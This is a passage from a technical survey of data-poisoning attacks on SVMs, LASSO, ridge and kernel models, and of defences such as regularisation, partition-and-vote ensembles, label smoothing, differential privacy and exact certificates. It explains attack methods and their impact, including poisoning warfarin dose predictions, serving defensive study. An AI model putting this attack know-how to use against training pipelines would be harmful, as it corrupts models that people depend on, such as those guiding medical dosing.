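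The theorem on SVMs doesn't cover the soft margin, which changes the result by capping the added point's α at C. For example, suppose the data come from the half-sphere distribution with ε = 0.01 in 2,000 dimensions. With 1,000 training examples and λ = 0.01, C is 0.05. If the offset is one of the penalised weights, κ² is 2, and one added example can move a decision value by at most 0.1. By a rough calculation, the clean SVM's decision values for northern test points are a little under 1, so one added example can't flip them and the attacker would need at least about ten. A maximum-margin SVM on the same data is vulnerable to a single added example. If the soft-margin SVM used C = 1 instead, the limit on the shift would be 2, and the stability bound would no longer rule out a one-example attack.

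### Worst cases and ordinary data

These limits hold for the worst distribution an attacker could pick, so we can infer little from them about typical data sets. For linear classifiers on 784 pixels, dη is already close to 0.8 when the attacker controls 0.1% of the data. With its constants included, the theorem of Hanneke and colleagues then only places the best guaranteed error somewhere between 1% and 100%. Their upper limit of 42dη falls below one half only if η is under 0.0015%, which is less than one image in a set of 60,000.

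Even a fairly simple assumption about the data, that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, changes the limit. Under this assumption, Gao and colleagues' result implies that an attacker who controls 0.1% of a large training set can flip at most about 14% of predictions in 784 dimensions, because the share at risk grows with √d rather than d.

Two of the experiments on targeted attacks also had nearly the same dη but different outcomes. When Koh and Liang altered a single photograph, dη was about 1.1, and more than half of the correct predictions flipped. The 100 replacements against nearest neighbours on handwritten digits correspond to a dη of about 1.3 for linear classifiers, yet most predictions stayed correct. The comparison is rough because the learners and tasks were different. But the lower limit of order dη depends on rare inputs whose labels can't be inferred from any other example,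 and most handwritten 7s look much like thousands of other 7s.

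## Does stronger regularisation protect the model?

For an SVM without an offset, one inserted example can move a decision value by at most Cκ², so the natural defence against poisoning is to lower C, or equivalently raise λ. Experiments mostly support this, but users rarely regularise strongly enough to get much protection, and below a certain value of C, lowering it further does not change predictions.

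### Strong and weak settings under attack

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) trained a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each of four learners to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 500 training images. They attacked both versions with full knowledge, adding up to 125 optimised images (20% of the enlarged training set). The linear SVMs had C = 0.01 and C = 100 (λ = 0.1 and 0.00001), the logistic regressions had C = 0.01 and C = 10, and the Gaussian-kernel SVMs had C = 1 and C = 100. The fourth learner was a ridge classifier, which fits the labels by least squares with a squared-norm penalty.

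The weakly regularised version was more vulnerable for all four learners. Demontis and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data and tested whether one version did worse more often than chance would explain. For both kinds of SVM and for logistic regression, the p-value was below 0.01, which is possible with ten splits only if the weakly regularised version did worse on every one. The ridge classifier's p-value of 0.02 corresponds to nine splits out of ten. On a face recognition task with 300 training images, the results were similar except for logistic regression, where the p-value of 0.10 was not significant. These tests do not measure how much worse the weakly regularised models did.

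The 2012 gradient attack on SVMs helps explain the difference. The gradient is proportional to the attack point's own α, which C limits, so moving the point has less effect when C is small. Consistent with this, barely altered digit images were very effective against the SVMs with a large C, while attacking the strongly regularised SVMs required large, visible changes.

The stability bound predicts the direction of this result but, as with the 2012 digits, is too loose to predict its size. Even at C = 0.01, with κ² = 100 and the offset ignored, the bound allows 26 poisoned images (5% of the enlarged set) to move a decision value by up to 26.

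Demontis and colleagues also tested attackers who had to optimise their poison against a stand-in model. The poison usually transferred best when the stand-in was regularised about as strongly as the victim, so keeping C secret may help a little. In some cases, poison made for a stand-in did more damage than poison made for the victim. The attacks with full knowledge therefore did not always find the most damaging poison, and an attacker could cause larger errors than those measured.

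### LASSO, ridge and the elastic net

Ridge regression penalises the squared weights, LASSO penalises their absolute values, and the elastic net mixes the two. The LASSO penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so people also use it to select features.

In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked LASSO, ridge and the elastic net on the detection of malicious PDF files. The 114 features counted how often particular keywords occurred in each file. They trained on 300 files and tested on 5,000, averaged the results over five runs, and tuned λ separately for each method. When poison made up 20% of the training data, LASSO's error rate rose from about 2% to about 20%. The error rates of ridge and the elastic net rose slightly less. Random label flips did far less damage. An attacker with only a separate sample of files did about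 as much damage as one who knew the training set.

Much less poison was enough to disrupt the choice of features. Xiao and colleagues compared the 30 most heavily weighted keywords before and after the attack, using an index that equals 1 for identical sets and 0 for an overlap no larger than chance, which is about eight keywords when 30 are drawn from 114. With less than 5% poison, LASSO's index was already close to zero. Ridge's choice was more stable, possibly because ridge spreads its weight over more features, so that each training point has less influence on the ranking.

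LASSO's selection is fragile because it depends on a threshold. If the objective is half the average squared error plus λ times the sum of absolute weights, a feature keeps a weight of zero as long as

|average of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))·xᵢₖ| ≤ λ,

where xᵢₖ is the value of feature k in example i. Suppose λ = 0.1 and this average is 0.095 over 300 examples. An attacker adds one example with xₖ = 1 and a prediction error of 2. If the other weights stay the same, the average rises to 0.101, and LASSO selects the feature. Its weight is tiny at first, so a change in the selected features need not cause a similar change in the predictions.

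An attacker may need to see the training data to exploit this. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that, for some feature selection problems, LASSO is very likely to be safe from an attacker who can't see the training set but highly vulnerable to one who can. In these problems, a few poisoned examples can make LASSO select one particular feature it would otherwise leave out, but the attacker has to inspect the data to find out which. The PDF attackers had an easier aim, because they wanted to raise the overall error, which didn't depend on any particular feature being selected.

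### Doses of Warfarin

In regression, the attacker can also choose any target value within the allowed range. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, attacked ridge, LASSO, the elastic net and unregularised least squares on data about patients, loans and house prices. They used 1,400 records from each data set, a third of them for training, and scaled every feature and target to between 0 and 1. Their strongest attack optimised each poisoned record's features and usually its target value. In the worst case, it raised the mean squared error to 155.7 times that of the clean model.

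Attacks did much more damage when they optimised the target values as well as the features. For LASSO on house prices with 20% poison, an adapted version of the PDF attack that optimised only the features produced a mean squared error of 0.054. The best attack, which optimised both, produced 0.369.

The patient data concern warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Doctors have to adjust its dose to each patient. The clean models predicted a median dose of 30 mg a week. The table shows how far the predicted doses moved when 20% of the training data were poisoned.

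| Share of patients | Minimum change in dose, ridge (%) | Minimum change in dose, LASSO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32 | 37 |
| 75% | 88 | 93 |
| 50% | 151 | 139 |
| 25% | 274 | 224 |
| 10% | 460 | 359 |

Ridge has a stability guarantee and LASSO doesn't, yet ridge did worse for the most affected patients. The guarantee can be very loose when λ is small, so this result doesn't contradict it. The experiment compares kinds of penalty and does not show how much a larger λ would have helped.

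### Choosing C when the data may be poisoned

Users normally set C or λ by cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four, measure the error on the fifth, repeat this for each part, and keep the setting with the lowest average error. On clean data, this procedure selects for accuracy, and for stability only as far as accuracy requires it. With more data, the most accurate λ also tends to shrink, as consistency requires.

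If the data contain poison, so does the part used for validation. Suppose that 10% of the examples follow a misleading pattern planted by an attacker. A weakly regularised model learns the pattern and misclassifies 5% of the clean examples and 10% of the poisoned ones, so its measured error is 5.5%. A strongly regularised model does not learn it and misclassifies 4% of the clean examples and all of the poisoned ones, so its measured error is 13.6%. The poison therefore leads cross-validation to select the value of C that gives the first model, although the second is better on clean data.

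Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, tested a way round this problem. The defender keeps a small set of trusted examples and uses it only to choose the penalty. They trained logistic regression on three pairs of classes: the digits 0 and 8, trousers and pullovers from Fashion-MNIST, and aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. Each training set had 5,000 images, of which the attacker could replace up to 1,750, or 35%. The trusted set had 500 images, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They compared four settings and optimised a separate attack against each:

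- With no penalty, the test error rose steeply under attack.
- With a penalty chosen by cross-validation on clean data and then held fixed, the error also rose steeply.
- With a very large fixed penalty, the error rose only moderately, but the model underfitted and was less accurate without an attack, especially on CIFAR-10.
- With a penalty relearned on the trusted set for each amount of poison, the model was about as accurate as the unregularised one on clean data and about as robust as the heavily regularised one under strong attacks.

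The learned penalty rose as the attacker added poison, then levelled off. It also depended on where the poison lay. In an artificial example with 32 training points and one poisoned point, the penalty was largest when the poisoned point was where it would have most harmed an unregularised model.

The attacker in these experiments knew the trusted set and chose the poison to maximise the loss on it, while the defender chose the penalty to minimise the same loss. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) had already proposed this setup. A larger trusted set was not always better for the defender, because it also helped the attacker find poison that works on new data. With learned penalties, a smaller trusted set gave lower test error on digits and clothing but higher test error on CIFAR-10.

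Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that the PDF experiments were too pessimistic about regularisation because they held λ constant as the poison increased. They found that LASSO-type and squared-norm penalties gave similar protection once the defender chose their strength on trusted data, even though only the squared-norm penalty guarantees stability. This is good evidence that the strength of the penalty matters more than its form. But the attack finds only local solutions, and it fixed each batch of 350 poisoned images before optimising the next, so the strongest possible attack could do more damage than they measured, including against the learned penalty. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also cite results by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang suggesting that stronger regularisation can sometimes make outlier filters less effective, so a defender can't assume the benefits of the two defences add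 together.

### When every α reaches C

The effect of regularisation is easiest to calculate when it is very strong. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues consider an SVM without an offset that satisfies

C · maxᵢ Σⱼ |K(xᵢ, xⱼ)| ≤ 1.

The sum adds up the sizes of one training example's kernel values with all the training examples, itself included. Since no α can exceed C, the condition keeps the decision value of every training example between −1 and 1, whatever the labels are. No example can then get beyond the margin. In the dual problem, raising αᵢ changes the objective at a rate of 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ), which is never negative here, so the solver can raise every α to C. The decision value becomes

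f(x) = C Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x).

Each training example now contributes its own label to the prediction for x, weighted by its similarity to x. The examples no longer compensate for each other, as they did in the earlier example where an attacker flipped the label of one of ten identical points.

Because no kernel value exceeds κ², the condition always holds if C is at most 1/(nκ²), or equivalently if λ is at least κ²/2. For a Gaussian kernel, λ = 0.5 is enough. For the 2012 experiment with 100 images of digits, with κ² = 100, C = 0.0001 is enough, which is 10,000 times smaller than the value Biggio and colleagues used. But the threshold depends on the scale of the kernel. For one kernel Mohgaonkar and colleagues used on MNIST, even a C of around 100 counted as small.

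The vote makes it easy to find the fewest label flips that change a prediction. Each example contributes its weight to a total S if its label agrees with the current prediction, and minus its weight if it disagrees. Flipping the label of an example with contribution a lowers the total by 2a, so the prediction changes once the flipped contributions add up to more than S/2. Flipping the largest contributions first gives the exact minimum, because no other choice of the same number of labels lowers the total more. This only requires sorting a list, whereas the general problem for SVMs is NP-hard.

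Suppose ten training examples have the contributions

0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4, −0.5.

The total is 1.3, so the attacker must flip a label that contributes more than 0.65. Flipping the label that contributes 0.9 changes the total to −0.5 and reverses the prediction. Flipping the one that contributes 0.8 also works, but no other single flip does. Flipping any of the last five makes the prediction harder to reverse. A random flip therefore succeeds one time in five. Even this heavily regularised SVM can depend on a single label when a few similar examples dominate the vote.

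The result is different if all the examples are equally similar to the test point. Suppose 60% of them have the predicted label and 40% have the other. With 100 examples, ten flips produce a tie and an eleventh reverses the prediction. Reversing it takes 1,001 flips with 10,000 examples and 100,001 with a million. The attacker must flip about 10% of the labels at any sample size, because each flip moves one example from the majority to the minority. If the similarities all equal κ², the stability bound also gives 10%, so it is tight in this case.

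Once C is below the threshold, reducing it further shrinks β and every decision value in the same proportion, so an attacker still needs the same number of flips to change a prediction.

These counts also depend on leaving out the offset. With a free offset, the dual requires Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ = 0, so the α values can't all equal C unless the two classes have the same number of examples. If they do, flipping a single label makes the class sizes unequal.

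### Between memorising and voting

Kernel ridge regression, which replaces the hinge loss with the squared error, shows what happens at intermediate strengths. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels for any λ. The weights are

(K + nλI)⁻¹k,

where K is the matrix of kernel values between training examples, I is the identity matrix and k lists the test point's kernel values with each of them. The weights don't depend on the labels, so the same sorting method gives an exact count.

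Suppose 11 training examples all have positive labels. Each example has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.5 with every other example, and the test point is identical to the first example. When nλ is close to zero, the model reproduces its training labels. Almost all the weight is on the first example, so flipping its label changes the prediction even though the other ten labels are positive. When nλ = 10, the first example has a weight of about 0.077 and each of the others about 0.030. The attacker then has to flip five labels, because the prediction depends on all 11 labels instead of almost entirely on the first.

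Mohgaonkar and colleagues saw the same tendency on real images. When λ was small, a few flips could easily influence kernel regression, even with many training examples. When λ was larger, the team could prove much more robustness for models trained on separate parts of the data, which matters for the ensemble defences in the next section.

### The cost of a vote

A vote can be accurate if similar inputs usually belong to the same class. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested small-C SVMs on CIFAR-10, using features from SimCLR, a method that learns to represent images without labels. On the full training set of 50,000 images, they certified some correct predictions against as many as 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels. When they varied C and the number of training images, accuracy remained competitive at small C, though they acknowledge that such a small C may not give the best clean accuracy.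 These results depended heavily on the features, which a label-flip attacker could not affect.

With less suitable features, strong regularisation can greatly reduce accuracy. For a linear SVM with balanced classes, the vote weights each feature in proportion to the difference between its two class averages, no matter how noisy the feature is. Suppose one feature separates the classes perfectly, but its class averages differ by only 1. A second feature's class averages differ by 10, but its values are normally distributed within each class, with a standard deviation of 100. The vote gives the second feature ten times as much weight as the first. Even with a boundary midway between the class centres, the vote misclassifies about 48% of test points, whereas an SVM with a larger C could rely mainly on the first feature.

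Unequal class sizes cause another problem. The Drebin dataset contains about 120,000 harmless Android apps and 5,000 malicious ones. If every example had an equal vote, the detector would recognise a malicious app only if its average similarity to known malware were more than 24 times its average similarity to harmless apps. The user could give every malicious example 24 times the weight, but any harmless app that an attacker relabelled as malicious would then get that weight too.

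Strong regularisation also gives less protection if the attacker can choose inputs. Suppose a model with a Gaussian kernel has 1,000 training examples, each with a similarity of 0.1 to the target. If 600 have the predicted label and 400 have the opposite label, the sum of the labels weighted by similarity is 20 in favour of the prediction. An attacker who can only flip labels needs 101 flips to change the prediction. But an attacker who can replace examples can swap one with the predicted label for a copy of the target with the opposite label. The copy has a similarity of 1, so each replacement lowers the sum by 1.1, and 19 replacements, or 1.9% of the data, are enough however small C is.

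Regularisation can therefore stop one example from outweighing hundreds of others just because the model fits it closely. But it limits clean and poisoned examples alike, and it can't widen the gap when the vote is close. A user who has reached the small-C regime and wants more protection has to change the features, limit which inputs people can submit, or limit how many examples each person can contribute.

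## Which defences come with guarantees, and what do they cost?

Strong regularisation limits how far one example can move a model. Another defence, partition and vote, splits the training data into separate subsets, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote, so a poisoned example can corrupt only one vote. Levine and Feizi (2020) used this idea in *Deep Partition Aggregation* to certify individual predictions.

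### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi's method has four steps:

1. Assign each training example to one of k subsets using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the example's content into a number. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by k.
2. Train one model on each subset, using a procedure that always gives the same result for the same data.
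3. Give the test input to all k models and count their votes.
4. Return the class with the most votes, and break ties by a fixed rule.

An example's subset must depend only on the example itself. If the defender assigned examples to subsets in rotation, an attacker could insert one at the front and shift all the others into different subsets. Training must also be repeatable, because the guarantee relies on untouched subsets producing exactly the same models with and without the attack. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each subset and fix the random seeds of their neural networks. An SVM with a penalised offset doesn't need these steps, because its training problem has only one solution.

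Suppose 100 models vote 70–30 for the positive class. Inserting or deleting one example changes one subset, so at worst it turns one positive vote negative. Twenty such changes produce a 50–50 tie. The prediction is therefore certified against 20 insertions or deletions if ties go to the positive class, and against 19 if they don't.

Replacing an example means deleting one and inserting another, which can affect two subsets, so a 70–30 vote certifies only 10 replacements, or 9 if a tie would go against the winning label. Hanneke and colleagues' Stable Partition and Vote algorithm instead splits the data by position in the list, so a replacement affects only one subset and the same vote certifies 19. This works only if the attacker can't insert or delete examples.

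The certificate doesn't depend on how the individual models work. A poisoned example can affect only one vote, even if it is a thousand times longer than the legitimate ones, shifts a free offset or changes which features LASSO selects. The certificate also holds if the attacker knows the hash function and chooses the subset for each poisoned example. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the protection extends to backdoor attacks, provided the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data.

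As with the stability bound, a defender with only the poisoned data can still use the certificate, but it doesn't show that the prediction is correct.

### Many weak models

With k subsets, each model is trained on about 1/k of the data, and the certificate can't exceed k/2. Larger certificates therefore require more models, each trained on less data. The table shows this trade-off for neural networks on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000. The median certificate is the largest attack for which at least half of all test images are both correctly classified and certified.

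| Data set | Attacker's changes | Subsets | Accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | insertions or deletions | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST | insertions or deletions | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | insertions or deletions | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | insertions or deletions | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | insertions or deletions | 1,000 | 23.2 | 44.5 | none |
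| MNIST | label flips | 1,200 | 80.8 | 95.6 | 485 |
| MNIST | label flips | 3,000 | 57.7 | 93.9 | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | label flips | 50 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | label flips | 250 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | label flips | 1,000 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 392 |

With 3,000 subsets, each MNIST model trains on only about 20 images and is right half the time, but their combined vote is 93% accurate. Training all 3,000 models takes about 13.5 hours on one graphics processor, though many can be trained in parallel. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of subsets reduced both accuracy and the median certificate. The highest median there covered nine insertions or deletions, or 0.02% of the training set.

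The results are much better when the attacker can change only labels. The defender can then learn features from all the images without using their labels and train each small model on those features with the labels in its own subset. On CIFAR-10, the median certificates are 25 with 50 subsets and 124 with 250, almost at the maximum of half the number of subsets.

Levine and Feizi also used a specialised version of this method to distinguish the digits 1 and 7. It was 95.5% accurate, and it certified every correct prediction against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. By the vote-margin formula, certifying against that many flips takes at least 11,904 voters, so each voter trains on about one label. The features must therefore separate the two digits almost completely without any labels. As with small-C SVMs, the guarantee depends on features that the attacker can't change.

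Stable Partition and Vote, the learner behind the 42dη guarantee described earlier, splits the data into about 7ηn subsets and trains one model on each, using about 1/(7η) examples per model. An attacker who replaces ηn examples can therefore affect at most about one model in seven, and cannot change a prediction that more than 64% of the models agree on. For η = 1%, each model trains on about 14 examples, and more data increases the number of models but not their quality.

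Other ways of combining models may not do much better than partition and vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that partition and vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the individual models use the learner that needs the least data and the paper's conjecture about how much poison any learner can tolerate is true.

### Adding noise to the labels

Randomised smoothing also limits the influence of each label. The defender flips each training label with probability q, trains a classifier, and predicts the class that would be chosen most often over many such draws. Rosenfeld and colleagues adapted this technique to poisoning in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020).

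Suppose q = 0.4. A positive label stays positive in 60% of the draws. If an attacker changes it to negative, the added noise makes it positive in 40% of the draws. The classifiers therefore see only slightly different data with and without the attack. If a classifier trained on noisy labels disagrees with the winning class with probability at most p, where p is below one half, the prediction is certified against r flips for every whole number

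r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))].

For p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, the right-hand side is 19.9, so the certificate covers 19 flips. With q = 0.1, the right-hand side falls to 0.9, so the certificate covers none. More noise gives a stronger certificate for the same p, but it also makes the classifiers less accurate and tends to raise p.

Training thousands of classifiers on noisy labels would be slow. In linear regression, the decision value is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights don't depend on the labels, so Rosenfeld and colleagues could bound p mathematically, without sampling. This shortcut doesn't work for ordinary SVMs because their α values change with the labels.

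Certification greatly reduced accuracy on some data sets. According to Levine and Feizi, the smoothed classifier was less than 60% accurate on MNIST with all ten digits, and fewer than half of the test images were both classified correctly and certified against 200 flips. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 175 flips. For the digits 1 and 7, clean accuracy was 94.5%, but certified accuracy against 2,000 flips was below 70%.

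### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. A randomised learner is ε-differentially private if replacing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. This form of stability holds for every data set and every replacement, including deliberate ones. Ma, Zhu and Hsu examined differential privacy as a defence in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019).

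Each further replacement multiplies the limit by e^ε, so k replacements can change a probability by a factor of up to e^(kε). If ε = 0.1 and the learner misclassifies a certain test point with probability 1%, ten replacements can raise that probability to at most 2.7%, and 30 to at most 20%. With 47 replacements, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

Uniform stability helps determine how much noise this protection requires. Replacing one training point moves the weight vector of an SVM without an offset by at most 2Cκ. The defender can make the SVM differentially private by adding a random vector to its weights, whose typical length is proportional to 2Cκ/ε. In the earlier example with κ = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, C is 0.005 and the weight vector moves by at most 0.01. For 100 features and ε = 0.1, the standard noise distribution typically changes the decision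 value of an input of length 1 by about 1, which is enough to move many points from the margin's edge to the decision boundary or beyond it.

Setting ε = 1 would reduce the noise to a tenth of that, but five replacements would then be enough to remove the guarantee for a prediction with a 1% chance of error. Without noise, the same SVM guarantees the prediction for a point at the margin's edge against 99 replacements, so adding the noise weakens the guarantee for such a point.

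### Exact certificates for kernel SVMs

All the certificates above are lower bounds, so a prediction may survive far more changes than they guarantee. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) introduced LabelCert, an exact certificate for kernel SVMs without an offset. It determines whether any set of label flips within the budget can change a given prediction. Unlike the simple count for very small C, it works for any C.

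This is a bilevel problem, since the attacker chooses the labels and training then chooses the α values. LabelCert replaces the training step with the SVM's optimality conditions. Write ỹᵢ for the label of example i after the attack. The conditions require

ỹᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1 + uᵢ − vᵢ,

where neither uᵢ nor vᵢ can be negative. The value uᵢ measures how far the example lies beyond the margin's edge and can be positive only if αᵢ = 0. The value vᵢ is the hinge loss and can be positive only if αᵢ = C. Each example therefore adds three yes-or-no variables: whether its label is positive, whether α is held at 0 and whether α is held at C. The last two record whether it is a reserve point, a margin support vector or an error support vector.

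The conditions still contain products of unknown labels and unknown α values. Because a label can only be 1 or −1, a new variable z can replace each product αỹ if it satisfies

−α ≤ z ≤ α and α − C(1 − ỹ) ≤ z ≤ C(1 + ỹ) − α.

These inequalities force z = α when ỹ = 1 and z = −α when ỹ = −1. Similar inequalities replace the remaining products. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver searches for the flips that push the test point's decision value furthest towards the opposite class. If the value still keeps its sign, the prediction is certified. Otherwise the solver has found a successful attack, except when the value is exactly zero.

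Exact certification takes a lot of computation. With n labelled examples, the programme has 3n yes-or-no variables and about n² variables for pairwise products, so 10,000 examples would give 30,000 of the first and 100 million of the second. Solving time can grow exponentially, and *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* puts the practical limit at a few hundred training examples.

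LabelCert also applies to very wide neural networks trained on the hinge loss with a squared penalty on the last layer's weights, because these networks behave like SVMs without an offset. The SVM's kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the network's outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in its weights, averaged over random starting weights. With high probability, the output of a network of width w differs from the SVM's by at most on the order of (ln w)/√w. The certificate is exact only in the limit of infinite width.

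Sabanayagam and colleagues tested LabelCert mainly on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph using both their features and their links. They trained the models with 20 labelled papers from a two-class version of Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers. When the attacker could flip one label, certified accuracy was 79% for one graph neural network and 53% for another, but only 23% for a neural network that ignored the links. When the attacker could flip four labels, none of the models had any certified predictions.

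In these figures, the attacker can choose different flips for each test paper. Sabanayagam and colleagues also calculated how many predictions stay the same if the attacker must choose one set of flips for a whole test set of 50 papers, as in an indiscriminate attack. For a standard graph network, the share was 86% with one flip allowed, 56% with two, 44% with four or five, and 8% with ten. These calculations took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days.

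Sabanayagam and colleagues do not explain the plateau at intermediate budgets. One possibility is that the best attack makes the model put every paper in the same class. Predictions already in that class would not change, and changing them as well as the others might require many more flips.

An exact certificate can be smaller than one from partition and vote, because the two apply to different models. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) compared LabelCert with a partition-based method on the same two-class data. With 5% of labels flipped, certified accuracy was 69% for LabelCert and 67% for the partition-based method. With 10% flipped, it was 33% for LabelCert and 36% for the other method. The partition-based method also scales to graphs several orders of magnitude larger.

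### Counting flips inside each subset

The partition-and-vote guarantee is calculated as if a single label flip could change any model's vote, which is very pessimistic for a strongly regularised model trained on thousands of examples. EnsembleCert, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues introduced in 2026, computes how many flips each model can withstand, then finds the fewest flips that would change the overall vote.

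Suppose ten models vote 7–3 for the positive class and ties go to that class. An attacker must change three votes. The ordinary certificate assumes that one flip can change each vote, so it covers only two flips. But suppose changing the seven positive votes takes 15, 18, 20, 25, 30, 40 and 50 flips. The smallest successful attack then takes 15 + 18 + 20 = 53 flips, so EnsembleCert certifies 52. With more than two classes, changing a vote to a third class may take fewer flips than changing it to the runner-up. Mohgaonkar and colleagues solve the multiclass version as a knapsack problem, in time that grows with the square of the number of models.

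EnsembleCert needs fast counts for the individual models, so the main experiments used small-C SVMs and kernel ridge regression, for which sorting gives the counts. On CIFAR-10, kernel regression with a strong penalty had a median certificate of 219 flips with ten subsets. That was about 26.5% higher than the median of 173 with 1,000 subsets, where EnsembleCert gave the same result as the older method, and it took a hundredth as many models. On MNIST, the median was 356 flips with 12 subsets and 82 with 1,200.

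The comparison holds the type of model fixed, so it doesn't show that EnsembleCert has the largest certificates overall. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 linear classifiers, which also used SimCLR features, had a median certificate of 392 flips on CIFAR-10. Their median was over all test images. Mohgaonkar and colleagues counted only correctly classified images, and leaving out the misclassified ones makes a high median easier to reach.

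Whether splitting the data helps depends on how stable the individual models are. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate for kernel regression grew almost in proportion to the number of subsets when the penalty was weak, but shrank when it was strong. For small-C SVMs on the same dataset, the median certificate stayed about the same until the subsets became very small. This is plausible because such an SVM is already a weighted vote among its examples, so dividing them into groups adds little.

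In several experiments, one model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. For the digits 1 and 7, a single kernel regression model had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a budget where the best ensemble had a certified accuracy of zero. So partitioning mainly helps when the individual models are unstable, or when nobody can calculate how stable they are. EnsembleCert takes about 5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 50 subsets and nearly two minutes with 500.

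### Defences without certificates for single predictions

Many defences without guarantees need less computation and leave the classifier more accurate than those with guarantees, but the main evidence for them is that they stopped particular attacks. Koh and colleagues showed, using outlier filters, that a defence can stop older attacks and still fail against one designed to evade it.

*Curie* (Laishram and Phoha, 2016) tries to identify poisoned points by their labels. It clusters the training data by features, scores each example by its average squared distance from others in its cluster, adding a fixed penalty for each one with a different label, and removes the examples with the highest scores. Laishram and Phoha tested this filter with a linear SVM on 2,500 images of the digits 0 and 1, plus 25 to 125 poisoned images from the 2012 gradient attack, and reported that it found most of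 the poisoned images. The attacker knew the training data and the SVM's settings but did not try to evade the filter. When the label penalty is large, the filter mostly removes examples with the minority label in their cluster. An attacker could therefore make it remove legitimate examples by outnumbering them with poisoned ones in a small cluster.

Paudice and colleagues proposed a related method, label sanitisation, in 2018. It changes an example's label if most of its nearest neighbours disagree with it. This can repair scattered flips but can fail when an attacker flips labels in groups. If ten similar examples are each other's nearest neighbours and the attacker flips six of their labels, the method leaves those six alone and changes the four correct ones. Paudice and colleagues also developed a label-flip attack called LFA, which chooses flips for their effect on the classifier, not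 to evade relabelling.

In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) trained kernel SVMs against a simulated attacker. In each round, their method, FLORAL, finds the B examples with the largest α values and flips the labels of k of them, chosen at random. The SVM then takes one step towards the best solution for those labels. They proved that the procedure converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and takes small enough steps, but this guarantee doesn't limit how much damage poisoned data can do.

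In tests against flips of the most influential labels and against ALFA, alfa-tilt and LFA, FLORAL remained more accurate than the other defences tested as the attacker's budget grew. FLORAL's simulated attacker adapts to the SVM during training, but ALFA, alfa-tilt and LFA predate FLORAL and do not target its weaknesses.

Ranking the examples by α may be a weakness. In the earlier example with 21 training points, the harmful flip was at (4, 4), where α = 0. A simulated attacker with B = 20 would start with the other 20 points, whose α values are larger, and miss it.

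Levine and Feizi note that Sever, a method by Diakonikolas and colleagues (2019), provably approximates the model that clean data would have produced, but only under assumptions about the clean data's distribution. Where those assumptions hold, the guarantee applies even if attackers know the method, but it does not cover individual predictions. Sever trains a model, finds the direction in which the examples' gradients vary most, removes the examples that stand out in that direction, and repeats. To shift the average gradient by 1 with 3% of the data, an attacker needs poisoned gradients about 33 away from the clean average. This adds about 33 to the variance in the direction of the shift, which makes the poison detectable if the clean gradients vary much less. If they vary widely, as they may with sparse text features, the poison can go undetected.

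*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) is for defenders who have a small set of images that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. It first trains a neural network on a separate data set, CIFAR-100, to give similar features to images of the same class. SAGE then compares each training image with the verified ones and flags the image if its closest matches are mostly poisoned. It fits no parameters to the verified set, which would be too small to train a classifier.

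Han and colleagues tested SAGE on neural networks for image classification, not SVMs, using seven published clean-label attacks. Three of these targeted a single test image and four planted backdoors. In the single-target experiments on CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. At most 5% of the attacks still succeeded. All seven attacks are older than SAGE, so none was designed to evade it. If an attacker mixed several very different kinds of poison, a few verified examples would probably be much less useful.
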